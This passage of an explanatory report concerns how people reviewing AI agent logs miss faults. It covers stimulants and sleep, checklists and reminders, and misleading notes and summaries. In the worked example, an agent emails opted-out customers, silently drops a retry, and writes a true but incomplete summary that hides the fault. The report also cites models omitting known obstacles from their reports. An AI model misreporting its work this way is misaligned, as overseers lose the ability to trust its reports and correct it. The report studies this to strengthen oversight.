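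The same review reports that a distraction impaired the working memory of teenagers with ADHD only when they were on medication, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that methylphenidate protects people from distraction. In *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking*, however, healthy volunteers on modafinil did better than those on a placebo at the most difficult stages of memory and problem-solving tests, which is evidence that stimulants can help with hard thinking.

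If a stimulant did make reviewers bolder, it would presumably raise their criterion, but gambling tasks can't show whether it does.

### How stimulants can cause the next day's lapses

Stimulants can keep people awake after they stop work. *The Effect of Consuming Caffeine Before Late Afternoon/Evening Training or Competition* (2025) reviewed ten studies of 128 athletes. Most of them took 3 to 6 mg of caffeine per kilogram of body weight (225 to 450 mg for someone weighing 75 kg) between 4 p.m. and 7:45 p.m.

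The review could combine only four randomised trials, with 40 athletes in all. Caffeine reduced sleep by an average of 32 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 70 minutes to a gain of 5. The share of time in bed that athletes spent asleep fell by 4.9 percentage points. That drop was statistically significant, but it did not remain so when individual trials were left out. In one trial, athletes on caffeine spent 52 minutes awake after first falling asleep, compared with 29 on a placebo.

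Athletes often said they had slept badly even when measurements showed little change. Most of the studies that measured sleep used wrist monitors, which infer sleep from stillness and can mistake lying awake for sleeping, so the athletes may sometimes have been right. They had also exercised hard in the evening, which can itself disturb sleep, so a stimulant's effect on the sleep of a reviewer who has spent the evening at a desk could be larger or smaller.

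Losing 32 minutes of sleep every night for two weeks adds up to about seven and a half extra hours awake. In the model that links lapses to total excess time awake, that is about a quarter of the sleep debt of someone who stays awake for 18 hours a day over the same period. But these trials tested only single evenings, and regular users may become tolerant to caffeine's effect on sleep, so the actual debt could be smaller.

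Modafinil stays in the body for longer. In the Dutch air force trial, participants took 200 mg at midnight and went to bed at about 10 a.m., when 56% to 63% of the dose would still have been in their blood. *Modafinil subjectively does not impair sleep in aviators* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants slept 30% less after modafinil than after the placebo. They did not rate their sleep as worse, and slept for about the same share of their time in bed.

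The researchers suggest that modafinil reduces the need for recovery sleep. If so, sleeping less after a night on the drug would not harm a reviewer. But the drug might instead be preventing sleep that the reviewer still needs.

Earlier studies found that people slept less after modafinil but explained it differently. In *Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work. II*, Buguet, Montmayeur and colleagues (1995) recorded the sleep of 37 volunteers on the two nights after they had been awake for 64 hours. According to Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues, sleep after modafinil was shorter but otherwise fairly normal, which Buguet's team attributed to people needing less sleep. Estrada's team also found shorter sleep but thought that people were taking longer to fall asleep. Somewhat reassuringly, their participants performed about as well afterwards as those who had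 taken a placebo.

On the following night, the Dutch participants slept 25% longer than usual after the placebo but only 11% longer after modafinil, although the difference could have been due to chance. People with a larger sleep debt should sleep for longer, but about a quarter to a third of the dose would still have been in the participants' blood at 11 p.m. and may have been keeping them awake. We therefore can't tell from their shorter sleep whether modafinil left them with extra debt.

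The Belgian pilots felt the cost of modafinil the next day, even though they reported sleeping normally the next night.

| Time | Response time, modafinil | Response time, placebo | Sleepiness (0–100), modafinil | Sleepiness (0–100), placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | 333 ms | 383 ms | 20 | 36 |
| Noon | 330 ms | 348 ms | 32 | 21 |
| 4 p.m. | 327 ms | 353 ms | 27 | 17 |

At 4 p.m. the participants felt sleepier than after the placebo but still responded faster. If they had judged their performance by how they felt, they would have underestimated it, which is the opposite of the nighttime overconfidence that worries researchers.

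We found less evidence on methylphenidate. Its half-life is three hours, so about 3% of an immediate-release dose taken at 8 a.m. remains in the body at 11 p.m., compared with about 20% of one taken at 4 p.m. Long-acting versions release the drug over many hours, so this calculation doesn't apply to them. *Human Performance Enhancement* (2018), a report from the American defence think tank CNAS, lists sleeplessness, agitation, irritability and nausea as possible side effects of stimulants.

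A reviewer could therefore get into a loop of taking a stimulant to finish a late queue, sleeping less, having more lapses the next day and taking more of the drug to compensate. The soldiers who chewed caffeine gum on three successive nights went through part of this loop, since they slept much less during the day than the placebo group. CNAS suspects that uncontrolled caffeine use contributes to sleep disorders in the American military, where about two-thirds of personnel sleep for six hours or less. However, people who sleep badly also have more reason to drink coffee, so the poor sleep may instead be causing the caffeine use.

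Tolerance can make the loop harder to leave, because the usual dose no longer has its original effect. Van Cutsem and colleagues say that people become tolerant to caffeine quickly. Withdrawal adds to the problem, and after heavy amphetamine use it can bring exhaustion, long sleep and low mood. A team that relied on either drug through a busy month could perform worse than usual in the first days after stopping.

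### Risks to health

Most side effects of a single dose in healthy people are mild. Five of the 11 Belgian pilots reported problems on modafinil, including headache, diarrhoea, slight nausea, palpitations and nervousness, while two had headaches on the placebo. The Dutch trial recorded no adverse events, and neither caffeine nor modafinil noticeably affected participants' pulse, blood pressure or temperature.

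These trials provide little evidence about rare complications. Even if a reaction affected 9% of users, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of 32 participants had it. The Dutch team also excluded people who had a history of psychiatric illness or a sleep disorder, were pregnant, or took medicines that certain liver enzymes break down. An employer's review team would probably include people from several of these groups.

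Official prescribing information covers risks that would not show up in such small trials. For modafinil, it includes warnings about psychiatric reactions, such as mania, hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and severe skin reactions, including Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a blistering and peeling of the skin that can be fatal. Van Cutsem and colleagues mention regulators' concerns about both kinds of reaction. They are uncommon, but a person whose thinking becomes disordered may not recognise it.

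Methylphenidate and amphetamine usually raise heart rate and blood pressure slightly. This increase matters little for most healthy adults but can be dangerous for people with a serious heart condition, who may not know they have one. Both drugs can also trigger psychosis or mania, occasionally in people with no history of either. Large doses of caffeine can cause palpitations and anxiety, and people can buy it without being asked about heart problems.

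The drugs also differ in how likely people are to become dependent on them. Of the controlled drugs that American doctors may prescribe, those in Schedule II have the tightest legal restrictions. CNAS reports that d-amphetamine is in Schedule II because of its high potential for abuse, while modafinil is in Schedule IV and experts do not generally consider it addictive. Methylphenidate is also in Schedule II. Modafinil still has other risks, such as skin reactions.

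Modafinil can also make hormonal contraceptives less effective. It increases the activity of a liver enzyme that breaks down the hormones in many pills, patches and implants. The effect continues after the last dose, so American prescribing information recommends another method of contraception for a further month, and British information for two. An unplanned pregnancy could have serious consequences, because modafinil might harm a developing baby. Van Cutsem and colleagues cite one study that linked its use in early pregnancy to more birth defects and a later one that challenged the link.

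Long-term effects in healthy people are less certain. Van Cutsem and colleagues describe an experiment in which young rats became less responsive to the rewards of social play after two weeks on modafinil. Relative to body weight, the rats' daily dose was about 13 times the highest dose people usually take, so the result justifies more research but isn't evidence of harm in humans.

### Prescription law and consent

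An employer can't legally hand out prescription stimulants. But CNAS explains that American doctors can legally prescribe a drug "off label", meaning for a purpose the regulator has not approved, and often do. By some estimates, as many as 90% of modafinil prescriptions are off label. However, the US Food and Drug Administration has no procedure for approving a drug purely to enhance healthy people, so there is no official judgement that the benefits for a tired reviewer outweigh the risks.

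Armed forces have the most organised programmes for such use. All three American services covered by CNAS allow aviators to take d-amphetamine to sustain performance, and the air force also allows modafinil for some fighter and bomber crews. Military pilots in Singapore, India and the Netherlands can also use modafinil. Van Cutsem and colleagues say that these programmes are for pilots who are already short of sleep but must continue their mission. They also cite a review that recommends banning the use of modafinil as a general performance enhancer in the military.

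CNAS sets out four conditions that Colonel Michael Russo of the US Army's aeromedical laboratory proposed for the use of such drugs. The soldier must give informed consent, the drug must be safe for the intended use, the dose and use must fit the drug's purpose, and commanders must have fully explored non-drug alternatives.

AI review would seldom meet the last condition. A company can usually schedule another reviewer, pause the agent or leave the audit until morning, whereas a pilot halfway across an ocean can't hand over to a fresh colleague. The company may have no such option in an emergency, such as when a system is failing at 4 a.m. and only one engineer understands it, but these cases are too rare to justify a standing supply of drugs for ordinary night shifts.

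Consent is also difficult to secure. CNAS describes soldiers as vulnerable to real or perceived coercion from commanders. Employees can generally resign, but a manager who controls their pay and promotion may pressure them without giving an order. If half the team takes a stimulant and clears more transcripts, the manager may raise the quota for everyone. A reviewer could still refuse the drug, but might then fall behind.

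### The case for and against employer-backed use

The best argument for employer involvement is that some people will use stimulants anyway. CNAS cites studies suggesting that around 30% of students on some American campuses take ADHD drugs to study, and some of them will go on to jobs in AI review. CNAS also argues that the military's tolerance of unsupervised caffeine and supplements creates the most risk for the least benefit. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who sees a company doctor would be safer than one who buys pills from a friend. The doctor could check the reviewer's blood pressure and ask about contraception. The doctor could also arrange an advance test of how the drug affects that person, as Van Cutsem and colleagues recommend.

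Supporters can add that a missed fault may harm people outside the company. If a reviewer is the last safeguard before an agent changes a hospital's records, and no one else can take over, the public might reasonably prefer that the reviewer stay awake.

But CNAS's argument depends on the dangers of war, where greater alertness may save the soldier's own life. A reviewer who takes the drug bears the medical risk, while most of the benefit goes to the employer and its customers. The benefit is also small in rested people, and in tired people caffeine works about as well for several hours. An employer that pays for modafinil may be less likely to fix the shifts that made people tired. Reviewers would also have to share medical information with someone their employer pays, and they might hide a psychiatric history if they thought disclosing it would lose them work.

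On balance, the case for employers backing routine stimulant use is weak. A company can offer confidential medical advice without promoting any drug, which would provide much of the safety benefit while putting less pressure on staff.

Any policy also has to protect people who take these medicines as treatment. *Amphetamines Improve the Motivation to Invest Effort in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (Chong, Fortunato and Bellgrove, 2023) tested 20 people with ADHD on and off their usual medication and found that it made them more willing to make an effort. A workplace ban could deprive people with ADHD of a treatment that helps them do their job.

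*The impact of neuroscience on society* notes that sports competitions ban amphetamine, methylphenidate and modafinil as doping. Review differs from sport because its purpose is to catch faults rather than to find out who is best without help, so a reviewer who catches more faults on prescribed medication has not cheated anyone. Colleagues may still see the prescription as an unfair advantage, especially if bonuses depend on who finds the most faults. In that case, the employer can change how it pays bonuses without asking anyone what medicines they take.

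## How checklists, notes and logs affect error rates

Memory aids such as checklists, notes and logs can help even a fully alert reviewer, because they prevent forgetting and skipping rather than sleepiness. In laboratory experiments, reminders greatly increase how often people remember to do what they planned. The results for checklists are more mixed, as they sometimes help inexperienced people find more errors but made no measurable difference in several studies.

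### What a memory aid does

The table shows how memory aids could help the auditor with the 900-line database log.

| What the aid does | Example | Miss it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Lists what to check | "Did the agent change any table it shouldn't have?" | Stopping too soon, or not thinking to look |
| Marks the place reached | A tick beside line 650 | Skipping lines after an interruption |
| Keeps earlier details in view | A copy of the user's instruction on line 40 | Forgetting the instruction by line 700 |
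| Prompts a later action | "When the agent reports its totals, compare them with line 212" | Forgetting to make the comparison |

A place marker helps reviewers keep their place, which is harder after a night without sleep, and caffeine does little to restore this ability. Keeping earlier details in view matters most when reviewers can find a fault only by comparing distant lines. Programmers have the same difficulty with bugs that span several files. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) reports that code review often demands more than working memory can hold, and *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that working memory capacity affects whether people find such bugs.

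None of these functions makes a reviewer more alert, and the reviewer has to be awake enough to consult the aid. An audible reminder might rouse them briefly, as a telephone call did for Mackworth's observers, but so might any other noise.

### Reminder experiments

Storing information or steps outside the head is a form of cognitive offloading, which the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert define as using physical action to change what a task requires of the mind and so reduce mental effort. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments on one kind of offloading, setting reminders for things a person means to do later. It cites diary studies in which forgetting to do such things accounted for 50% to 70% of everyday memory failures.

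Gilbert's original experiments, in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, used a simple computer task in which people dragged ten numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box. Before starting, they might be instructed to drag circle 3 to the top instead. Nothing about that circle looked special when its turn came. People could either remember the instruction or immediately move circle 3 next to the top edge as a reminder.

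People set more reminders when they had to remember three instructions instead of one, and when arithmetic questions interrupted them. They also made more errors under these conditions when they had to rely on memory alone. Written reminders should therefore help most when a reviewer has several open questions and is often interrupted.

In a later and harder version of the task, people typically carried out 50% to 60% of their intentions from memory and 90% to 100% with reminders. But they had to remember for only a few seconds, and they knew which circle to watch for. A reviewer may have to wait an hour and then recognise the right moment in unfamiliar text. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* describes an experiment over a longer period, by Fellers and colleagues, in which people told to set reminders were more likely to finish tasks on time.

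The harder task also tested whether people use reminders sensibly. Participants earned 10 points for each intention they carried out from memory, but fewer if they used reminders. Someone who remembers 55% of items unaided earns an average of 5.5 points per item, so perfect reminders are worth using only if they earn more than 5.5 points each. People tended to choose reminders even when memory would have earned them more. In AI review this would usually be a minor mistake, since writing a line takes seconds and a missed fault may do far more harm.

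Gilbert and colleagues report that people's predictions of their own accuracy influenced how many reminders they set, regardless of how accurate they were. In one experiment, the predictions were unrelated to accuracy, yet people still acted on them. Reviewers who trust their memory too much may therefore skip notes they need.

The review cites evidence that reminding people when to act can work better than reminding them what to do, so "When the emails go out, check the total" might be more useful than "Check the total".

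### Surgical checklists

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced a 19-item checklist. Teams went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals, after the province announced that hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

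| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Both changes in Ontario could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. This is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one close to the near-halving at the eight hospitals.

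The eight hospitals changed much else when they introduced the checklist. The researchers first told each team where its care fell short, then helped train the staff. All the hospitals added team briefings, and three changed where they gave patients antibiotics. Across all eight, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%.

One hospital improved far more than the rest. Its rate of correct antibiotic use rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% of patients to 3.6%. This hospital alone accounts for over a third of the overall fall in complications, although the result remained statistically significant without it. A hospital that already gives antibiotics on time has less to gain from a reminder.

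Better compliance with the listed steps can't explain all of the improvement. At two hospitals, staff completed all six tracked steps no more often than before, yet complication rates fell from 11.6% to 7.0% at one and from 7.5% to 5.5% at the other. The briefings may have helped, or staff may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer's presence in the operating room made no difference to the results, but staff could be aware of the study without one.

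How staff used the checklist may also have differed. From mid-2010, Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, which draws on an editorial by the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, doubts that such figures reflect real use. Nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training.

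Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, although it was compulsory. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose checklist was complete. The odds were no lower when staff completed only part of it, and 57% higher when they did not use it. Much of this difference probably comes from the patients rather than the checklist, since a team rushing to save someone's life has less time to complete it.

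When an organisation requires a checklist for AI review, reviewers could tick every box without reading the log, so a completed checklist isn't evidence that they read it.

### X-rays and heart tracings

Surgical teams use checklists mainly to make sure they carry out known steps. Reviewers of AI outputs usually have to find errors without knowing what or where they are, which is more like reading an X-ray.

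In *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students* (Kok, Abed and Robben, 2017), 40 medical students had an hour to examine 18 chest X-rays. Half of them had a checklist of body regions, common pitfalls and diagnoses that people often miss. On the 13 images with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities and the others found 41.9%, a difference of about three abnormalities per student. On images with one abnormality, the rates were 27.5% and 25.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

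The checklist did not seem to cause more false alarms. Students who used it correctly judged 37.5% of the normal images to be normal, compared with 32.5% for students without it, but the test included only two normal images. Eight of the 20 students who used the checklist said its main disadvantage was the time it took.

Experienced readers seem to benefit less from checklists. In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) tested whether a checklist prevents satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality leads readers to miss others. Twenty readers examined 57 chest X-rays twice, once with an artificial lung nodule added. The nodule did not make them miss other abnormalities, but their overall accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for readers in an earlier experiment who had described their search aloud (0.5 is guessing and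 1 is perfect). The study did not compare the checklist with ordinary silent reading, so it is not good evidence that the checklist did harm.

Those readers had to look away from the image to use the checklist, so Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, tried a spoken version with 20 radiologists. Even with the spoken checklist, the added nodule raised the radiologists' criterion for reporting other abnormalities. An auditor who has just found a harmless bug might likewise tick every remaining item on a checklist and still dismiss a real fault.

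One explanation for the difference is that radiologists, unlike students, already have a search routine that a checklist can disrupt. Many people who review agent logs are probably closer to the students in this respect.

Checklists may work better for checking a decision than for making it. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015) asked 16 trainee cardiologists to interpret 12 electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and then check each answer. The trainees used a list of six features, such as rate and rhythm, to check half the recordings, and were only told to check the other half.

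The trainees initially made an average of 1.5 errors per tracing. They corrected 0.27 of these with the checklist and 0.04 without it, or roughly 18% and 3%. The researchers counted both missed and wrong diagnoses as errors, so the trainees could not have improved just by reporting more diagnoses.

Checking took 32 seconds with the list and 21 without. On average, the trainees made one additional correction for every 48 seconds of extra checking. They might have done as well without the list if they had spent longer, though their eye movements also showed that they examined the details more closely when they had it.

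In an earlier experiment by the same team, doctors examined a simulated heart patient and then checked their diagnosis with a checklist. The checklist helped only if they could examine the simulated patient again. This suggests that in AI review, a checklist is most useful when the reviewer can go back to the log.

### Code review

A simple instruction may give most of the benefit of a checklist. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 software developers to review 160 lines of code that contained two security flaws. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log and scrambled stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break. Some developers got no special instructions. The rest knew that the researchers were interested in security, and some of these also had a checklist.

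| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 46% | 68% |

The last figure comes from the paper's own count of 28 developers out of 41, because the percentage it prints (61%) is a mistake.

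The differences between the three security groups could all be chance. Even the short checklist, which the researchers wrote for this particular code and limited to relevant items, did not clearly help. With about 40 developers in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the instruction alone had a very large effect. If AI review is similar, telling people to look for work the agent left out of its report could help more than giving them a long form.

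Developers were less likely to find the logged password if they reported longer interruptions, and more likely to find it if they spent longer on the review. These are correlations, but we would expect them if people lose their place or stop too soon.

Other trials had mixed results for both detection and false alarms. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers found about 35% of defects with a checklist and 43% without one, but the differences in detection, effort and false alarms were not statistically significant. Braz and colleagues also describe a study by Oladele and Adedayo in which students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. Two experiments with software requirements found no difference in the number of defects people detected.

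The difficulty of the material may explain some of this disagreement. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* concludes that checklists help with complex reviews but may make people do worse on simple ones. That would fit the X-ray results, where the medical students gained most on images with several abnormalities.

### Checklists in work with AI

*An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested a checklist for people working with an AI system. Fourteen radiographers, who take X-rays and often give a first opinion on them, interpreted X-rays from five patients. A coloured map showed them which areas the AI had focused on. They then interpreted the same X-rays with the AI and a checklist, which included a section on how to treat the AI's feedback.

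Nobody improved, and three radiographers changed correct answers to wrong ones. The total number of correct answers fell from 51 to 47 out of 70, which could be chance. Confidence rose in some people and fell in others. Five cases are too few to measure accuracy well, and seeing the same X-rays twice may have discouraged people from changing their minds.

The experiment also can't show whether a checklist helps people catch an AI's mistakes, because the researchers used only cases that the AI had judged correctly. The 2026 experiments that did count missed faults tested no memory aids, so the case for checklists and notes in AI review rests on evidence from other kinds of work and on reasoning about how they would help with a particular log.

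### A 300-step agent run

Suppose a company asks an agent to refund and notify customers after a billing error, and the agent's log runs to 300 steps. At step 12, the agent finds 412 affected customers in the customer database, 37 of whom have opted out of email and should get a letter instead. At step 240, it sends the emails, and the log reads "412 sent, 0 failed".

Step 240 looks fine by itself. A reviewer who half remembers step 12 may even find the number 412 reassuring, because that is how many customers were affected.

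Before starting, the reviewer writes a short checklist:

- Did the agent keep to every instruction and limit?
- Do its totals match the earlier figures they depend on?
- Did it fix or report everything that failed?
- Does its closing report agree with the log?

While reading, the reviewer also keeps a running note of claims to verify. By the end, it looks like this:

| Step | Claim or limit | When to check | Outcome |
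|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 412 customers affected, 37 opted out of email | When emails go out: expect 375 | Step 240: 412 sent. Flag |
| 58 | Each refund is £18 | When refunds go out: expect £7,416 | Step 195: £7,416. Fine |
| 131 | Letter template won't load; agent says it will retry | Before the closing report | No retry by step 300. Flag |

The reviewer does the subtraction at step 12, while both numbers are on the screen. At step 240, they don't have to remember the customers who opted out. They only have to notice that emails are going out, look at the note and compare 412 with 375. The difference of 37 is the number of people who should not have been emailed.

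The reviewer should then reread step 12, because the note may be wrong, and search the steps between 12 and 240 for a legitimate reason, such as the user telling the agent to email everyone. If there is none, they flag step 240.

The entry for step 131 helps the reviewer catch a different kind of fault. The agent never tried again, so no later line in the log looks wrong. The reviewer can see from the open entry that something is missing, much as a list of five spreadsheets would have helped in the earlier quarterly summary example.

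The note reminds the reviewer of the earlier figure when it matters. The log contains everything in the note, and a reviewer could find the 37 customers by searching it for "opted out", but they would have to suspect a problem first.

Reading the log at 12 seconds a step takes an hour. Writing fifteen notes at 20 seconds each would add five minutes, plus the time spent on comparisons. The reviewer also has to be attentive enough at step 12 to see which details will matter later. If they are tired and write only "412 customers affected", the note will match step 240 and make the fault look correct.

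## How memory aids can mislead a reviewer

People remember less of what they expect to find in a record, so a reviewer who relies on notes, logs or summaries may not notice errors in them. In experiments, most people accepted a word that a researcher had secretly added to a list they had typed less than a minute earlier. Checklists and AI-written summaries can also mislead by drawing attention away from what they leave out.

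### Forgetting what is on record

In 2011, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported that people recalled fewer trivia statements if they expected a computer to save them than if they expected it to erase them. This became known as the Google effect. In another experiment in the same paper, people answered trivia questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colours of words such as "Google", apparently because they were already thinking about computers.

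The colour-naming result has not replicated. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with 234 people and found no significant effect. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions* describes another attempt, with 117 people in Germany, that took account of Sparrow's objections to the 2018 replication. Its results were about nine times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

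These failures aren't evidence about memory. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one failed replication of the 2011 paper, but it tested the colour-naming experiment, not the memory result. Evidence is mixed on whether people remember information better when they think it has been deleted. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, researchers at a 2018 conference described repeated failures to find this effect. But in *Internet use, users, and cognition*, people again recalled more of the statements they thought the computer had erased, whether or not they had been told to remember them. Trust may explain some of the disagreement, since the effect has appeared after practice with a computer that saved reliably but not after practice with one that didn't.

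The loss is larger in experiments that first let people rely on a record. Participants write down several lists of words and use them in memory tests, then take a test without their list. Those who expected to have it usually recall far fewer words than those who knew they wouldn't, often with an SMD of 0.8 or more. *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability* (Kelly and Risko, 2022) found that putting less effort into learning the words explained part of the loss but not all of it.

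The loss is much smaller when people only have to recognise a word. Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues (2025), in *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?*, combined five experiments and found an SMD of 0.28. In the largest, 118 people recognised 75% of the words when they had expected to have their list and 81% when they had not. False alarms hardly differed (16% and 15%). People who expected the list were also slightly more reluctant to say they recognised a word (c rose from 0.09 to 0.18). The paper describes this as greater readiness, but by its own formula a higher c means more reluctance.

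Recognition is probably the better guide when something in the log reminds the reviewer of an earlier detail. For example, a line that changes the customer table may remind them that the user mentioned that table. But if a letter template fails to load and the agent never retries it, no later line provides a reminder. The reviewer then has to recall the failure unaided, and relying on a record could do much more harm.

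People who rely on a list may also remember its general theme better than its details. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, found that people who relied on a list recalled fewer of its words and more words that fitted its theme but had not been on it. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, examined whether people also lose track of how the items relate to one another and, judging by the title, found that they do. A reviewer might similarly remember that the user restricted the database but not which table was off limits.

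All these losses appear when people unexpectedly lose the record. In *Cognitive offloading reduces internal memory processing* (2026), children aged 10 and 11 did as well as adults when both had their written lists. When Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, made it harder for people to rely on outside information while copying patterns, participants copied less well but remembered the patterns better in a surprise test. Surprise may also account for some of the loss, as *Let it go* points out for reminders that suddenly disappear. A reviewer with accurate notes therefore has little reason to memorise the log. But if the notes are wrong, the reviewer may have only a weakened memory to check them against.

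### Changes people miss in their own lists

Risko, Kelly and colleagues tested whether people notice when someone alters a record they made (*Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, 2019). Students listened to lists of about 20 words, one word every four seconds, and typed them into a file. After each list, the screen went dark while they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file reappeared, they used it to report which words they had heard, and rated how sure they were of each. The file was unaltered for the first three lists, but on the fourth a researcher added an unrelated word while the student was counting.

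In the table, "accepted" means that people gave the added word at least about a 50% chance of being genuine or, in the third experiment, rated it "probably" or "definitely" genuine. The last column shows how many people identified the added word after the researchers told them there might be one. Guessing would succeed about 5% of the time.

| Experiment and position of the added word | People | Accepted it | Identified it when told |
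|---|---|---|---|
| First, start of list | 36 | 47% | 53% |
| First, middle | 36 | 86% | 28% |
| Second, middle | 40 | 53% | 28% |
| Third, start | 60 | 77% | 27% |
| Third, middle | 60 | 78% | 18% |

All 72 students in the first experiment copied out the added word, but 19 of them gave it 0% confidence. The number who copied it therefore overstates how many were fooled.

Some students later remembered the added words as genuine even without the file. In a surprise test in the second experiment, students said 60% of the added words had been on the final list, close to the 66% for real words. In the third, the figures were 48% and 70%. They accepted at most 4% of entirely new words. So a reviewer who has read a false record may sincerely confirm it from memory when someone investigates an incident weeks later.

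Students in the third experiment may have got into the habit of answering yes, because every word in the earlier tests was genuine. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, dealt with this by asking 160 people online to type out only the words they believed they had seen. About 71% still included the added word.

The exact rates probably don't apply to AI review. The lists were random, so any word would fit, whereas an odd line in a log might stand out. But the students had typed the list themselves less than a minute before, while a reviewer may return to a log after several days.

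### When the system under review keeps the record

A reviewer of an agent's work is usually in a weaker position than these students, because the reviewer never saw the original events. If the log is wrong from the start, the reviewer has no memory of the events to check it against. The experiments more closely resemble cases where a record changes between two readings, such as a shared plan that the agent updates as it works.

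Such changes can be accidental. An agent condensing its notes during a long run might shorten "email only the customers who have not opted out" to "email the customers". A reviewer who read the original in the morning could easily accept the shorter version in the afternoon.

The source of each record matters. Software that carries out an agent's actions can log every command as it runs, without involving the model. The model writes the notes and closing report itself, so a reviewer who uses the report to check the agent is relying on the agent to describe its own mistakes.

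### Ticking a checklist without looking

Even a checklist written by people can give false reassurance, including when reviewers look before ticking each item. More than half of the developers who had Braz and colleagues' seven-item checklist still missed the logged password. A manager who saw only the completed form would have thought their review was thorough.

Repetition could make this worse. A reviewer who has truthfully ticked "totals match" on fifty runs has good reason to expect the next total to match too. There is a hint of this in an earlier list experiment by Pereira and colleagues, in which 32 students only had to rate each word as it appeared. Before the added word appeared, the correct answer had been yes for roughly fifty words in a row, and 94% of the students accepted the added word. When a different group had to type the words out, 71% included it. But the first group were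 students in a laboratory and the second were paid online workers, so the format may not explain the difference.

Instead of a tick box, a form could ask for a specific detail from the log, such as "How many customers had opted out, and at which step?" A reviewer could still copy the answer from a faulty summary, but could not answer from habit alone. This suggestion is based on reasoning rather than studies, and such questions take longer to answer than ticking a box.

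A checklist can also narrow what a reviewer looks for. Braz's developers were far more likely to find the logged password if they knew to look for security problems. If instructions can direct attention that strongly, a security checklist might lead reviewers to overlook a wrong total. Passing a required check may also narrow the search, as it perhaps did for the programmers in the Python study who ran only that check.

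Broad checklists may instead lead reviewers to check places they would otherwise skip. The list of body regions probably helped the medical students with complicated chest X-rays in this way. This is a reason to organise a checklist for AI review around the parts of a run, such as instructions, actions, errors and the closing report, as well as around known faults. A reviewer could also read part of the log before opening the checklist, so that the list doesn't determine everything they look for.

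### What AI-written summaries leave out

A summary has to omit most of the log to be useful. For example, if an agent should have emailed 375 customers about a billing error but emailed all 412, its summary might read, "Found 412 affected customers, issued all refunds and sent 412 emails with no failures." Every part of that is true, but it omits that 37 of the customers had opted out of email, the one detail that would reveal the fault.

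This kind of omission is unlikely to be random. An agent that overlooked the opt-outs when it sent the emails will probably overlook them again when it describes what it did. A summary could therefore keep 95% of the important details in a typical run but a much smaller share of those that expose faults. OpenAI's finding, described earlier, that two of its models more often failed to mention known obstacles is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

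Summaries can still help if the alternative is a tired reviewer skimming hundreds of lines. Suppose a reviewer would notice 60% of faults in the full log, but 90% of those whose telltale detail appears in a summary. Then:

share of faults caught from the summary = share whose telltale detail it includes × 0.9

The summary is better only if it includes the telltale detail for more than two-thirds of faults (0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.67). If it includes that detail for half of the faults, the reviewer catches 45% of them. These numbers are invented, but an organisation could estimate the real ones by planting faults in logs, summarising the logs with its usual system, and counting how many faults a careful reader could still detect from the summaries.

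A second model might write a better summary because it did not make the original mistake. But its summary would still leave out some details, possibly including the one that matters, and two similar models may leave out the same things.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

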